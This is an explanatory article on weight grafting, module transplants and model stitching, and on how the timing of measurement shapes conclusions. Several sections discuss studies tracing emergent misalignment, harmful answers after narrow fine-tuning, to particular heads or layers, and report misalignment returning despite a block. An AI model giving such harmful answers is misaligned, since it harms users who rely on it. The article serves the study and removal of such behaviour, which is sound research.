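# How a recipient network adapts to transplanted weights, and how the time of measurement changes the conclusion

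## What is transplanted, what is trained afterwards, and what is measured when

In a weight transplant, researchers copy some of the weights, or learned numbers, from one trained neural network (the donor) into another (the recipient) and check whether a behaviour transfers with them. Some of these experiments aim to find out which part of the donor causes a behaviour, such as refusing a dangerous request, while others aim only to move a skill between models with little computation. Because the copied part fits badly at first, experimenters often train the combined network for a while before reporting how it behaves. The result then reflects both the copied weights and the training. To separate the two effects, a reader has to know which weights the experimenters copied, which they trained and when they measured the behaviour.

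### The parts of a network

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model still used in this research, has 124 million of them. The calculation runs through a stack of layers. Each layer combines a list of numbers with its own weights and passes a new list to the next layer. These intermediate lists are called activations, and they change with the input even though the weights stay the same.

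Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks each one up in a table of vectors, the embedding, and carries one vector per token up through the layers. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, because each layer only adds to it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, write the two additions that a layer makes roughly like this, with Norm for a rescaling step:

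$$z' = z + \text{Attn}(\text{Norm}(z)), \qquad z_{\text{next}} = z' + \text{MLP}(\text{Norm}(z'))$$

The first addition comes from the attention block, which moves information between tokens using several parallel heads. A head's query and key matrices determine how strongly each token draws on the tokens before it, and its value and output matrices determine what the head takes from those tokens and what it adds to the stream. The second addition comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which processes each token separately through thousands of small units called neurons.

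Every block reads from the same stream and adds to it, so a researcher can replace a block with the corresponding block from another model of the same design, and the network will still run. Its output may not be sensible, however, because two networks trained separately may use quite different directions of the stream for the same information. The donor's block then receives input encoded differently from the input it was trained on, a problem called interface mismatch. The mismatch is usually milder when both networks descend from the same earlier model.

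Training starts from random weights and changes them a little at a time to reduce the error on examples. Pretraining does this on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller and narrower set, such as questions with polite answers. Experimenters can also freeze some weights, holding them fixed while training the others.

### Weight graft, module transplant, stitching

A weight graft copies individually chosen weights. The standard definition comes from Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, whose donor is a fine-tuned model and whose recipient is the same model before fine-tuning. A mask $\gamma$ holds a 1 for every weight to copy and a 0 for every other weight, and the grafted model is

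$$\bar\theta(\gamma) = \gamma \odot \theta_{\text{ft}} + (1-\gamma) \odot \theta_{\text{pre}}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. If the fine-tuned weights are (5, 7, 9), the pretrained ones (4, 7, 2) and the mask (0, 0, 1), the graft is (4, 7, 9). With masks of fewer than 8,500 weights, about 0.01 percent of the RoBERTa language model, Panigrahi and colleagues recovered roughly 95 percent or more of the fine-tuned accuracy on most of their classification tasks. They trained no weights after the graft. They did, however, find the mask by optimising it on the task, so the task's data had a hand in choosing which weights to copy.

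A module transplant copies a whole part of one network into another. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) builds hybrids from a base model and a version of it trained to refuse harmful requests. One hybrid takes all the attention matrices from the safer model, another takes all the MLP matrices, and others take five consecutive layers or half the network. The experimenters then divided the MLP weights into blocks of four layers to narrow the search. Formally, a module transplant is a weight graft whose mask covers complete modules, but the network's architecture determines the region to copy, rather than an optimisation that selects the best-scoring weights.

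Stitching joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small trained map, the stitching layer. Al-Zuraiqi (2026), in *Neural Organ Transplantation (NOT)*, credits Bansal and colleagues with formalising the method in 2021, with a single linear layer as the join. If $f_D$ stands for the donor's layers up to some depth and $f_R$ for the recipient's layers after it, the stitched network computes

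$$f_R(S(f_D(x))), \qquad S(h) = Ah + b$$

and training adjusts only $A$ and $b$. The point is to remove interface mismatch of a simple kind. If a linear change of code is enough to make the late layers work, then the donor's activations contained what those layers needed.

### Copying weights is different from copying activations

Much work on locating behaviours uses activation patching, which copies activations and leaves all weights unchanged. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, copied both the activations and the weights of the same attention head, which makes the two methods easy to compare. They studied Pythia, a family of small language models with public checkpoints from many points in training. The task is to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, but early in training the models prefer John, the repeated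 name. In the finished model, one head accounts for much of the reduction in the repeated name's score. The donor is the finished model, and the recipient is an early checkpoint of the same model.

To copy the activation, Dahiya and Blondin ran the finished model on a prompt, recorded the head's output and inserted it into the early model's run on the same prompt. This left the early model's weights unchanged, and the inserted values apply only to that prompt. (They call this an "activation graft", which is unrelated to the weight graft defined above.) To copy the weights, they replaced the early model's query, key, value and output matrices for that head, along with the head's own biases, with those of the finished model, then ran the early model normally. The head then had to compute its output from the input it received from the early model's lower layers.

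They measured the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the repeated one. In the 160-million-weight model, copying the weights moved it from −0.753 to +0.849, a change of 1.60. Copying the activation raised it by 0.58, and copying the activation of a control head with similar output size raised it by 0.01. In the 410-million-weight model, the changes were 2.58 for the weights and 0.75 for the activation. Copying the weights had the larger effect in both models, but these were separate experiments, and Dahiya and Blondin advise against pooling them. The activation copy tests whether the finished head's output improves the answer on a given prompt, while the weight copy tests whether what the head has learned still works on the early network's own signals.

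The two methods can also identify different parts of a model. Sun and colleagues compared them on models before and after training to follow instructions. For an instruction to write in capital letters, copying activations identified attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights identified mostly neurons in shallow layers. Disabling the middle heads sharply reduced performance, but installing them in the base model restored little of it. They conclude that these heads probably gather and route a signal that the shallow neurons create. A part's activations can therefore matter a great deal to a behaviour even if its weights don't store that behaviour.

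### What to train afterwards

Once the donor's weights are in place, the experimenters have to decide what may still change. Any such training is adaptation.

- They can train nothing, as in the experiments of Panigrahi and colleagues and of Dahiya and Blondin. *Beyond Learning* (2026) makes the same choice for a practical purpose: it swaps attention and MLP matrices between models with no training at all.
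- They can train only the join, with both networks frozen, as in stitching.
- They can train only the transplanted part, so that it adjusts to its new surroundings.
- They can train the layers next to the transplant, so that the surroundings adjust to it, with or without the transplant itself.
- They can train everything.

Al-Zuraiqi's method ends with a brief "recovery fine-tuning" after the donor's layers are inserted. In an older study of image classifiers, *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) used much heavier training after the transplant. They copied the first few layers of an eight-layer network, gave the remaining layers random weights, and then trained either those layers alone or the whole network.

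### The score at step zero and the score after training

Let $B$ be any score for the behaviour in question, such as accuracy, a logit difference or the share of harmful answers. $B(0)$ is the combined network's score just after the transplant, before any adaptation, and $B(t)$ is its score after $t$ training steps. The immediate effect of the transplant is $B(0) - B_R$, where $B_R$ is the score of the untouched recipient. With $B_D$ for the donor's own score, the immediate effect as a share of the gap between the two networks is

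$$\frac{B(0) - B_R}{B_D - B_R}$$

The donor scored 3.790 in the smaller Pythia model above, so the share is (0.849 + 0.753) / (3.790 + 0.753), which equals the 35.3 percent that Dahiya and Blondin report.

$B(0)$ shows whether the donor's weights suffice to produce the behaviour in an otherwise unchanged recipient. A high value is good evidence that they do, because no training after the transplant could have supplied the behaviour. A low value is much harder to interpret. Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, copied layers from a GPT-2-small model trained on English stories into models trained on program code, and scored how well the activations predicted recordings of human brains reading sentences. With all twelve donor layers copied, three of the four recipients stayed near 0.07 and the fourth fell to about −0.01, compared with 0.114 for the donor. When Parra also copied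 the donor's embedding table, four layers were enough to reach the donor's level. The layers were therefore usable but had been receiving the wrong input. Parra adds that without a trained stitch, a failed transplant could mean either that the two models use incompatible codes or that the donor has nothing worth transferring.

$B(t)$ shows whether the donor's weights are a useful starting point for training. In the design of Yosinski and colleagues, it is the only informative score, because the upper layers start at random and $B(0)$ would be at chance however good the copied layers were.

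Using $B(t)$ to answer a question about $B(0)$ can lead to a wrong conclusion. In an invented example, a recipient gives harmful answers 2 percent of the time and the donor 40 percent. The combined network gives them 3 percent of the time right after the transplant and 38 percent a thousand training steps later. The training may have repaired a bad join, letting the donor's weights produce the harmful answers, or the training data might have taught any network to give them. We can't tell which from these four numbers. We also need the score of the same recipient after the same training without the donor's weights.

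### What can become of a transplant

In a hypothetical experiment, a donor network ends every answer with a remark about the weather. Experimenters copy its twelfth layer into a recipient, find that the remarks appear in the recipient's answers too, and then train the whole recipient on questions and answers about cooking. Four things can then happen to the transplanted function.

It may be kept. The remarks continue, and they stop as soon as someone puts the recipient's original twelfth layer back.

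Training may overwrite it. None of the cooking answers mentions the weather, so the training changes the twelfth layer until the remarks disappear.

The recipient may absorb the donor's habit of mentioning the weather. Suppose a few of the cooking answers used in later training mention the weather, but too few to teach the habit to a network without the donor's layer. The recipient keeps mentioning the weather even after its original twelfth layer is restored, because other layers have learned to produce these remarks during training.

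The recipient may instead relearn the behaviour from the training data, where nearly all the cooking answers end with a remark about the weather. A recipient that never had the donor's layer learns to do this from the same data.

These can occur together, and a high $B(t)$ is consistent with all of them except complete overwriting. Relearning in particular can look like a successful transplant. After finding their masks, Panigrahi and colleagues also reset the chosen weights to their pretrained values and trained only those weights on the task. On QNLI, a test of whether a sentence answers a question, this reached 87.4 percent accuracy, compared with 84.7 percent for the graft with the donor's values. The higher-scoring network contained none of the donor's values, although the donor had helped choose which weights to train.

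### Tracing an unwanted behaviour to particular weights

AI safety researchers are often interested in behaviour that nobody intended to train. The best-known recent case is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. People who want to remove this tendency, or check for it in other models, would like to know which weights carry it.

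Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, replaced the outputs of five attention heads in an emergently misaligned model with the outputs of the same heads in the original model. In the version trained on risky financial advice, misaligned answers fell from 50.7 to 12.5 percent, while replacing random heads in the same layers left the average at 55.3 percent. The effect is large, though the test used only nine prompts, with sixteen answers to each. The test also changed activations rather than weights. The five heads may pass on a signal that weights elsewhere create, as the middle heads seem to in the work of Sun and colleagues. If so, editing the heads' own weights would leave the source of the signal in place.

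Timing also matters in studies that intervene on weights. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) deleted a small set of weights before the harmful fine-tuning and found less emergent misalignment after it. That score, taken at $B(t)$, reflects what training could build without those weights. It doesn't show whether the same weights carry the behaviour in a model that is already misaligned. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) took an adapter (a small trained addition to the weights) fitted on a base model and attached it to the finished chat model with no further training. Misalignment carried over only at increased strength, and peaked when the adapter was multiplied by 2.5 to 3. The experimenters suspect a mismatch between the weights the adapter was fitted to and the weights it was attached to. Someone who had tried only low strengths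 could have concluded that the adapter did not carry the behaviour.

An engineer who wants to remove a transplanted behaviour needs to know what happened to the transplant. If it kept its function, deleting the transplanted weights removes the behaviour. But if the recipient absorbed or relearned the function, the deletion may do nothing, and the engineer will wrongly believe the model is fixed. There is some evidence that training can bring back an unwanted behaviour despite a block on it. *BLOCK-EM* (2026), which involves no donor, reports fine-tuning a model on harmful financial data while blocking the misaligned behaviour at layer 20. After two passes through the data, the misalignment rate was still about 32 percent. Substituting the original model's activations reduced misalignment more in the layers before the block than at the block or after it, which the experimenters regard as weak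 but consistent evidence that those earlier layers help bring the behaviour back.

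## Measuring the transplant before any further training

An experimenter who measures $B(0)$ and then stops doesn't have to work out what later training contributed. Panigrahi and colleagues designed their weight grafts for this kind of measurement. Their definition from the previous section rearranges to

$$\bar\theta(\gamma) = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \gamma \odot (\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}})$$

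In this form, a graft keeps the fine-tuning changes selected by the mask $\gamma$ and undoes the rest. The main difficulty is choosing $\gamma$.

### Choosing which weights to copy

An obvious choice is to copy the weights that moved furthest during fine-tuning. Panigrahi and colleagues tried this and found that it does badly when the mask is very small. They searched instead for the mask with the lowest loss, a measure of error, on the task itself:

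$$\underset{\gamma\,:\,\|\gamma\|_0 \le s}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ \mathcal{L}_T\big(\gamma \odot \theta_{\text{ft}} + (1-\gamma) \odot \theta_{\text{pre}}\big)$$

Here $\|\gamma\|_0$ is the number of ones in the mask, and $s$ is the largest number allowed. There are far too many masks to try one by one. Gradient descent, the standard training method, needs quantities that it can change a little at a time, and an entry that must be 0 or 1 is not such a quantity. So they attached a real number $S_i$ to every weight and passed it through the sigmoid function $\sigma$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. They also gave the search a starting point, a base mask holding the 0.001 percent of weights that had moved furthest:

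$$\gamma = \gamma_{\text{base}} \odot (1-\sigma(S)) + (1-\gamma_{\text{base}}) \odot \sigma(S)$$

At the start, every $\sigma(S_i)$ is close to 0, so $\gamma$ is almost the same as the base mask. Increasing $S_i$ removes weight $i$ from the mask if the base mask includes it, and adds it otherwise. The search runs for only 100 steps, which keeps the mask close to the base mask and therefore small. Only $S$ changes during the search, while the donor's and recipient's weights stay fixed.

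The main experiments used RoBERTa-base and 13 classification tasks, with masks covering at most 0.01 percent of the weights. With 4,096 training examples per class, the fine-tuned donor averaged 92 percent accuracy on single-sentence tasks and the graft averaged 91.3 percent. On tasks that compare two sentences, the donor averaged 84.3 percent and the graft 80.9 percent. The graft gave the same answer as its donor on roughly nine in ten test items. GPT-2 small needed masks about five times as dense for a similar result.

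For four of the tasks, Panigrahi and colleagues compared the fitted mask with two others of the same size, one that selects weights at random and one that selects the weights with the highest Fisher information in the pretrained model. Fisher information estimates how strongly each weight affects the predictions. The scores are percentages, measuring F1 on QQP and accuracy on the other tasks.

| Task | Fine-tuned donor | Graft, fitted mask | Graft, Fisher mask | Graft, random mask |
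|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 92.3 | 92.4 | 90.8 | 77.8 |
| AGNews (topic of a news item) | 92.7 | 91.1 | 80.3 | 65.8 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question) | 88.0 | 84.7 | 65.1 | 50.7 |
| QQP (are two questions duplicates) | 79.6 | 76.3 | 57.0 | 51.6 |

A random mask a hundred times as large scored only 50.7 percent on QNLI, which is about chance, so the graft's performance depends on which of the donor's weights it includes.

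It also matters how the experimenters trained the donor. The donors above learned by plain stochastic gradient descent. Panigrahi and colleagues also fine-tuned donors on single tasks with AdamW, a very common alternative that sets the size of the step separately for each weight, and found no sparse graft that performed well. Sparse grafts worked again when they added an $\ell_1$ penalty to the fine-tuning, which means adding

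$$0.001 \times \sum_i |\theta_{\text{ft},i} - \theta_{\text{pre},i}|$$

to the loss. Moving any weight then has a cost, and many weights stay near their pretrained values. Panigrahi and colleagues don't establish why AdamW has this effect. One plausible reason is that it takes sizeable steps even for weights with small gradients, and so spreads the skill over a great many small changes. An AdamW donor performs the task about as well as the others, so a failed sparse graft from one would not mean that the donor had learned nothing. The pattern isn't universal either. A donor trained with AdamW on eight tasks at once did yield sparse grafts without the penalty.

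### Retraining the same weights produces a different network

As the previous section reported, retraining the chosen weights from their pretrained values gave a better score than the graft on QNLI. On SST-2 and AGNews the two were within 0.2 points of each other. These scores alone might suggest that it makes little difference whether the values are copied or retrained.

The graft can score much higher than the retrained network on data from a different source. Panigrahi and colleagues took networks prepared for QNLI and tested them on SNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The graft scored 80.1 percent and the retrained network 66.4. The exact size of this gap is uncertain because the retrained network's score had a spread of 7.1 points across the five training samples, compared with 2.9 for the graft. On MNLI, a similar task with more varied text,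 the graft scored 71.8 percent and the retrained network 67.0. When the new data resembled the old, as with film reviews followed by restaurant and shop reviews, the two were nearly equal, at 89.5 and 88.9 percent.

Two networks can differ from the pretrained model in exactly the same few thousand positions, do about equally well on the training task, and still have learned different things. This supports Panigrahi and colleagues' reason for not retraining. They wanted to find the skill in the model as ordinary fine-tuning had left it, and they note that retraining "can change the training mechanism itself". If they had retrained and then reported 87.4 percent on QNLI, that score would have come from a solution that their donor may never have used.

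The graft also behaves differently from the donor. The donor, the complete fine-tuned model, scored only 62.1 percent on SNLI, 18 points below the graft taken from it. Panigrahi and colleagues suggest that the graft keeps a core skill and leaves behind changes that suit only the training data. That reading is reasonable, but it means a graft can show a behaviour more strongly than its donor. This could matter to a safety researcher, because a small graft that behaves badly more often than its donor does not by itself prove that the experiment went wrong.

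### Fitting a mask is also a form of training

Panigrahi and colleagues are right that they do no retraining, in the sense that every weight takes its value from one of the two original networks. But they find the mask by optimising on labelled examples, and a choice of 8,500 weights out of 85 million can encode about 125,000 bits. The labels of a balanced two-class training set with 4,096 examples per class amount to only 8,192 bits. In principle, a mask could encode the answers to its own training set many times over, whatever the donor had learned.

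There is decent evidence against this. Panigrahi and colleagues report that sparse grafts cannot fit their training sets perfectly, and that their accuracy is only about 1 point higher on training data than on test data, compared with about 12 points for the fully fine-tuned QNLI model. Also, when the donor had learned eight tasks together, a mask fitted for one task helped with that task and a few closely related ones but did little for the others.

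Another of their results suggests that mask fitting can still produce some of the improvement we would otherwise credit to the donor. They merged the masks for a group of tasks, and the merged graft kept around 70 percent of the donor's gain in accuracy on those tasks. Ten more steps of gradient descent on the merged mask raised the figure to around 80 percent, even though every weight still had either its donor value or its pretrained value.

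A good control would run the same search on a donor fine-tuned for an unrelated task, or on random changes of the same size as the real ones. Any accuracy gained there would come from the search itself. The random masks in the table don't provide this comparison because they were not optimised.

### Grafts chosen by hand or by activation

Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, needed no fitted mask. They chose complete components of the network themselves, and they let the choice change from one token to the next while the model read a sentence. For component $c$ at token position $t$, the network uses

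$$\tilde\theta_c(t) = \begin{cases} \theta_c^{\text{pre}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 0 \\ \theta_c^{\text{ft}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 1 \end{cases}$$

Researchers fine-tuned four language models of one to a few billion weights on invented facts about which actors had appeared together in films. They then gave the models prompts such as an actor's name followed by "starred in a movie with". In one graft, the model uses its fine-tuned weights while it processes the actor's name, its pretrained weights for the next few words, and its fine-tuned weights again for "with". Later tokens can still use attention to access what the fine-tuned weights computed at the name.

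An answer counted as correct if the right name was among the model's five most likely next tokens. Using the fine-tuned weights at only the actor's name and the last token nearly restored the accuracy of the fully fine-tuned model. Using them everywhere else gave almost no correct answers. A general incompatibility between the two sets of weights is an unlikely explanation for this failure, because they worked together in the first graft.

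In some models and sentence forms, fine-tuned weights at just one of the two places were enough. According to Nief and colleagues, the model can either attach the new fact to the actor while reading the name or look the fact up just before answering. If either route can produce a behaviour, a graft at one place can succeed even though restoring the original weights there would not remove the behaviour.

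Nief and colleagues then separated the effect of learning the facts from the effect of learning the format. They trained a second model, the recipient, on sentences of the same form, but without the facts in the direction that the test asks for. (A model that has learned "A starred with B" generally can't complete "B starred with".) The recipient had therefore already learned what sort of answer to give. At the last token, they copied into it the MLP blocks and the matrix that writes the attention heads' output back to the stream. This worked nearly as well as copying the complete attention and MLP blocks. Leaving out the output matrix reduced top-five accuracy in Gemma, one of the four models, by 29 percent. Because the recipient had been trained on the same format, the improvement must come from the facts. A comparison with an ordinary pretrained model could not have shown this.

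The evidence comes mostly from artificial sentences. Nief and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma on twenty Wikipedia articles about recent films and rephrased versions of each. The two places together again nearly matched full fine-tuning, but either place alone did less well than in the earlier tests.

*Beyond Learning* uses another way of choosing, and applies it to models that differ by more than a small fine-tune. The experimenters ran donor and recipient on the same mathematics problems and recorded, for each weight matrix $m$, the average size $a_m(t)$ of its outputs at the newest token. They ranked the matrices by

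$$s(m) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|a_m^{\text{donor}}(t) - a_m^{\text{recipient}}(t)|\,\big]$$

and copied the $K$ matrices with the highest scores. The difficulty with this ranking is that a matrix can produce different outputs merely because its input has changed, even if its own weights are the same in both models. The ranking therefore finds the places where the two models behave differently, which need not be where the differences arise.

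Some of the gains are large in relative terms. When the base version of Google's Gemma-2-2B received 64 matrices from the version tuned to follow instructions, its accuracy rose from 6 to 14 percent, while the donor scored 30. When Microsoft's Phi-3.5 received 64 matrices from the older Phi-3, its accuracy rose from 16 to 26 percent, and the donor again scored 30. In the most striking case, Phi-3 rose from 6 to 12 percent after receiving matrices from a donor that scored only 8. *Beyond Learning* reports this as a recovery of 300 percent and interprets it as cooperation between the two models' parts.

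However, the test had only 50 questions, and the recovery of 300 percent is a rise from three correct answers to six, when the donor got four. The experimenters also tried five values of $K$ and reported the best one for each limit on answer length. They chose the direction of the transplant by checking which model did better on the same questions. If five networks all had a true accuracy of 20 percent and made mistakes independently, the best of them would score about 27 percent on average on 50 questions. Transplanted versions of one model don't make independent mistakes, so the inflation here is probably smaller, but it is still large enough to cast doubt on most of the gains.

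The length limit causes another problem. In the case with six correct answers, the model had only 32 tokens to work out and state each answer. A transplant that only made the model's answers shorter would raise that score without improving its mathematics. I would give more weight to the Gemma result at 512 tokens, where the model has room to work, although that result too amounts to four extra correct answers.

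### What an immediate success shows

When a transplant works immediately, the result applies only to that recipient, which may itself contribute much of the behaviour. In the table above, the random graft scores 77.8 percent on film reviews. It changes so few weights that the untouched RoBERTa model must score about the same, so RoBERTa could already classify most reviews correctly before any fine-tuning. The successful graft added about 15 points and relied for the rest on what the recipient had already learned about language. The same few thousand weights would presumably do nothing in a network that had not been trained on language.

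Whether a transplant counts as a success also depends on how it is scored. In an informal experiment from 2026, for example, the experimenter pasted activations rather than weights, using a Qwen model fine-tuned on bad medical advice and the clean model it came from. With the clean model's activations pasted into 17 of its attention heads, the fine-tuned model gave 27 safe answers out of 36, according to a language model that judged them blind. The fine-tuned model alone gave 3 safe answers, and the clean model gave 30.

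The experimenter then tried to install the bad behaviour in the clean model by adding the average difference between the two models' activations at one layer. On multiple-choice questions, this removed the clean model's preference for safe answers. Its margin in favour of the safe answer fell from 25.1 to −0.2, while a random change of the same size left it at 19.9. But when the model wrote its answers out, 9 of 15 were still safe and only two were unsafe. Before the change 14 had been safe, and with the random change 12 were. The experiment is small and used a single random seed, but it gives a good reason to check written answers before concluding that a transplant has worked.

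Grafting weights might not produce this repair. The experimenter describes the bad model's fine-tuning as an adapter on the MLP matrices. If the fine-tuning changed nothing else, the 17 heads have identical weights in both models, and grafting those weights would have no effect. The heads would then be passing on a harmful signal that the MLP blocks create, much as Sun and colleagues found for instructions about capital letters.

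### Why an immediate failure is ambiguous

Parra, whose transplants from an English-trained model into code-trained ones were described earlier, also ran a set of experiments with almost entirely negative results. Parra replaced one part of a recipient at a time, either its embeddings or one of its twelve blocks, and measured how well the activations at each later depth predicted the brain recordings. Each of the four recipients has 90 combinations of a replaced part and a depth the replacement could affect, for a total of 360.

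Of the 360 positions tested, two differed from the untouched recipient after correction for multiple testing. Both were in the recipient trained on machine code, and one was better while the other was worse. Parra warns against concluding from this that no single block of the donor holds anything that makes its activations resemble the brain's, because of interface mismatch, which here can involve the typical sizes of the activations as well as their coding.

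A small example shows how this can hide a working part. Suppose that the recipient uses the first number in its stream to mark plural nouns and the second to mark the past tense, and that the donor does the reverse. A donor block that has learned to react to plurals reads the second number. In the recipient it will react to the past tense instead. The block does exactly what it learned to do, but the experimenter sees no sign of it. More generally, if the donor's activations are related to the recipient's by a fixed invertible matrix, $h_D = Qh_R$, and the donor's block adds $f(h_D)$ to its stream, then a working transplant would have to add

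$$Q^{-1} f(Q h_R)$$

whereas a plain copy adds $f(h_R)$. The two can be completely different even though $f$ itself is intact.

Parra's larger transplants show that this was at least part of the problem. The donor's early blocks worked when transplanted together with its embeddings, even though several of the recipient's own blocks still had to process the result. English embeddings alone did not reproduce the donor's performance. The single-block experiments alone would not have revealed that the donor's early layers carry this function. Small effects are also hard to see because the donor scored only 0.114, while networks with random weights averaged 0.064 on the same sentences.

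Even when the two networks share an ancestor and their coding is likely to be similar, a transplant can fail for other reasons. The mask may be too small for a skill that training has spread widely, as with the AdamW donors. The copied part may also depend on another part that was not copied. In the experiments of Nief and colleagues, the weights used to look up a fact at the last token worked properly only if the model also had suitably trained attention at the actor's name. An experimenter who copied only the last-token weights into a plain pretrained model could easily have concluded that those weights did not contain the facts.

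Mixing weights can also disturb a network's output in a way that obscures information it still contains. Nief and colleagues found that some of their grafts gave most of the probability to common words such as "the", and they suspect that the mixture of features made the model's predictions uncertain. They therefore counted the top five tokens and treat their scores as a lower bound on what the model can retrieve. Under a stricter score, some partial successes would have looked like failures.

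An experimenter can rule out some of these explanations without any training. If the combined network can also no longer write or answer questions normally, the transplant has probably damaged it, and the missing behaviour is little evidence about the donor. If the network still works normally, the experimenter can copy a larger region, or add the layers that supply the part's input, and see whether the behaviour appears. Copying the complete donor must reproduce the donor's score, and Parra used this to check the procedure. If the cause is still unclear, the remaining options are to rearrange the donor's units to match the recipient's before copying, or to train a small stitching layer between the two.

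## Training only the connecting layer

Training only the stitching layer is about the smallest adaptation an experimenter can make. The stitched network computes $f_R(A f_D(x) + b)$, with the donor's early layers $f_D$ and the recipient's late layers $f_R$ frozen. Image networks hold one number per channel at each position in a grid over the picture, and the stitching layer applies the same $A$ and $b$ at every position. In a transformer, it applies them to every token. With 512 channels on each side, $A$ has 262,144 entries, so even this small adaptation allows considerable learning.

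Experimenters usually choose $A$ and $b$ in one of two ways. They can train on task loss, using inputs $x$ with known answers $y$:

$$\min_{A,b}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(f_R(A f_D(x) + b),\ y\big)\big]$$

Or they can match activations. If $h_R(x)$ is what the recipient's own early layers produce for the same input, they solve

$$\min_{A,b}\ \mathbb{E}\,\big\|A f_D(x) + b - h_R(x)\big\|$$

which needs no answers at all. With task loss, any activations will do as long as the recipient then answers correctly. With activation matching, the map has to reproduce what the late layers would normally receive. Much of the dispute over stitching turns on this difference.

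### The case for reading a good stitch as shared content

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the stitching layer in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014). Their recipient was AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers. It mislabels 43 percent of the test photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. They replaced its first layers with those of donors trained on ImageNet, on Places (a collection of scenes) or on both, and trained the stitching layer on task loss. The table gives the percentage of photographs that each stitched network mislabelled.

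| Donor's training pictures | 1 layer replaced | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 43 | 46 | 46 | 46 | 50 |
| ImageNet and Places | 43 | 46 | 47 | 49 | 52 |
| Places | 43 | 47 | 50 | 54 | 65 |

When Lenc and Vedaldi connected the donor's layers directly to the recipient, with no map between them, the mismatch at the interface pushed the error above 99 percent. They concluded from the trained maps that the first several layers of such networks are "interchangeable, and hence equivalent".

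*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) gives the best argument for this inference. The late layers were trained only on the recipient's own activations, and a linear map can rotate, stretch and mix the donor's channels but can't compute much. A good score therefore has to come from distinctions that the donor's activations already contained. The stitching penalty is the stitched network's error minus the recipient's.

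The map might learn the task by itself, so Bansal and colleagues tested a donor with random, untrained weights. The penalty was high, especially at deep layers, whereas a map that could do the task alone would have succeeded with this donor too. They also report that when all of the recipient's late layers are trained, instead of just the map, the results may not distinguish a trained donor from a random one. On this evidence, training only the small map is a better test of the donor than heavier adaptation, because the network can learn less from the adaptation data.

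Bansal and colleagues found that stitching two networks that differed only in their random starting weights added at most about 3 points of error at any layer. Using donors that had learned their features without labels added at most about 5. Better donors also improved the recipient. Early layers trained on 25,000 images raised the accuracy of a network trained on 10,000, and early layers from a wide network helped a narrow one, while the reverse swap did not help. If the connecting layer were mainly responsible for these results, the direction should hardly matter. The researchers interpret the results as support for what they call the "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which all successful networks end up with roughly the same internal representations.

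*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (Insulla, Huang and Rosasco, 2025) shows that similar activations keep the error of a stitched network low, provided that the recipient's late layers don't react too abruptly to small changes. It bounds the extra error by a measure of how similarly the two networks arrange the same inputs. The "Anna Karenina" conclusion depends on the converse, that a low error implies similar activations, which this bound doesn't establish.

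### Stitching colours and noise into a digit classifier

In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) tested the converse with networks whose knowledge they controlled. They added coloured backgrounds to handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. One network learned from images in which only the digit predicted the label, and another from images in which only the colour did. They trained the map on images in which each digit had its own fixed colour, so both networks could do the task. With the colour network as donor and the digit network as recipient, the stitched network scored higher than the digit network alone at every layer they tried.

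The images still contained digits, though, so some information about a digit's shape might have passed through the donor even though the donor's task didn't require it. Smith and colleagues therefore removed the digits. They trained a new donor to classify plain patches of colour and the recipient to classify ordinary grey digits. They then trained and tested the map on colour patches alone, with each colour assigned to a digit, so that a red patch might count as a 0 and a green one as a 1. The recipient scores 99.0 percent on digits, and the stitched network scored 100 percent on colours wherever they placed the join. The one-point difference isn't meaningful, because plain colours are easier to tell apart than digits. But two networks are usually considered compatible when the stitched network does at least as well as the recipient, so a donor trained without any digits would count as fully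 compatible with a digit classifier.

They then replaced the donor network's activations with random vectors. They drew one vector for each of the ten classes and fed the map 6,000 noisy copies of each. The stitched network again matched the recipient. This also worked on a much larger network trained on ImageNet, whose accuracy on real photographs is 76.1 percent. Accuracy on the noise was 96.6 percent when it was inserted before the third of the network's blocks of layers and 100 percent when it was inserted deeper, but stayed below 5 percent when it was inserted before the first or second block.

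In another experiment, they used a single network as both donor and recipient. They cut a digit classifier in two, rejoined the halves with a stitching layer and trained only that layer on labels shifted by one, so that a picture of a 7 counted as an 8. This also worked, most easily in the later layers. The network must represent 7s and 8s differently to tell them apart, yet the stitching layer let its representation of a 7 serve as its representation of an 8.

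### How a linear map can relabel clusters

Smith and colleagues think that these stitches succeed largely because the donor's activations form well-separated clusters, one per class. A short calculation shows how far that alone can go. Let $c_k$ be the centre of the donor's cluster for class $k$, and let $r_k$ be any activation that the recipient's late layers already label as class $k$. Put the centres side by side as the columns of a matrix $C$, and the $r_k$ as the columns of $R$. Ten random vectors in a space of hundreds of dimensions are almost certain to be linearly independent, and in that case $C$ has a pseudoinverse $C^{+}$ with $C^{+}C = I$. Choosing

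$$A = R\,C^{+}$$

gives $A c_k = r_k$ for every class at once. An activation a little way from the centre, $c_k + \varepsilon$, goes to $r_k + A\varepsilon$, and the recipient still labels it correctly if $A\varepsilon$ is small.

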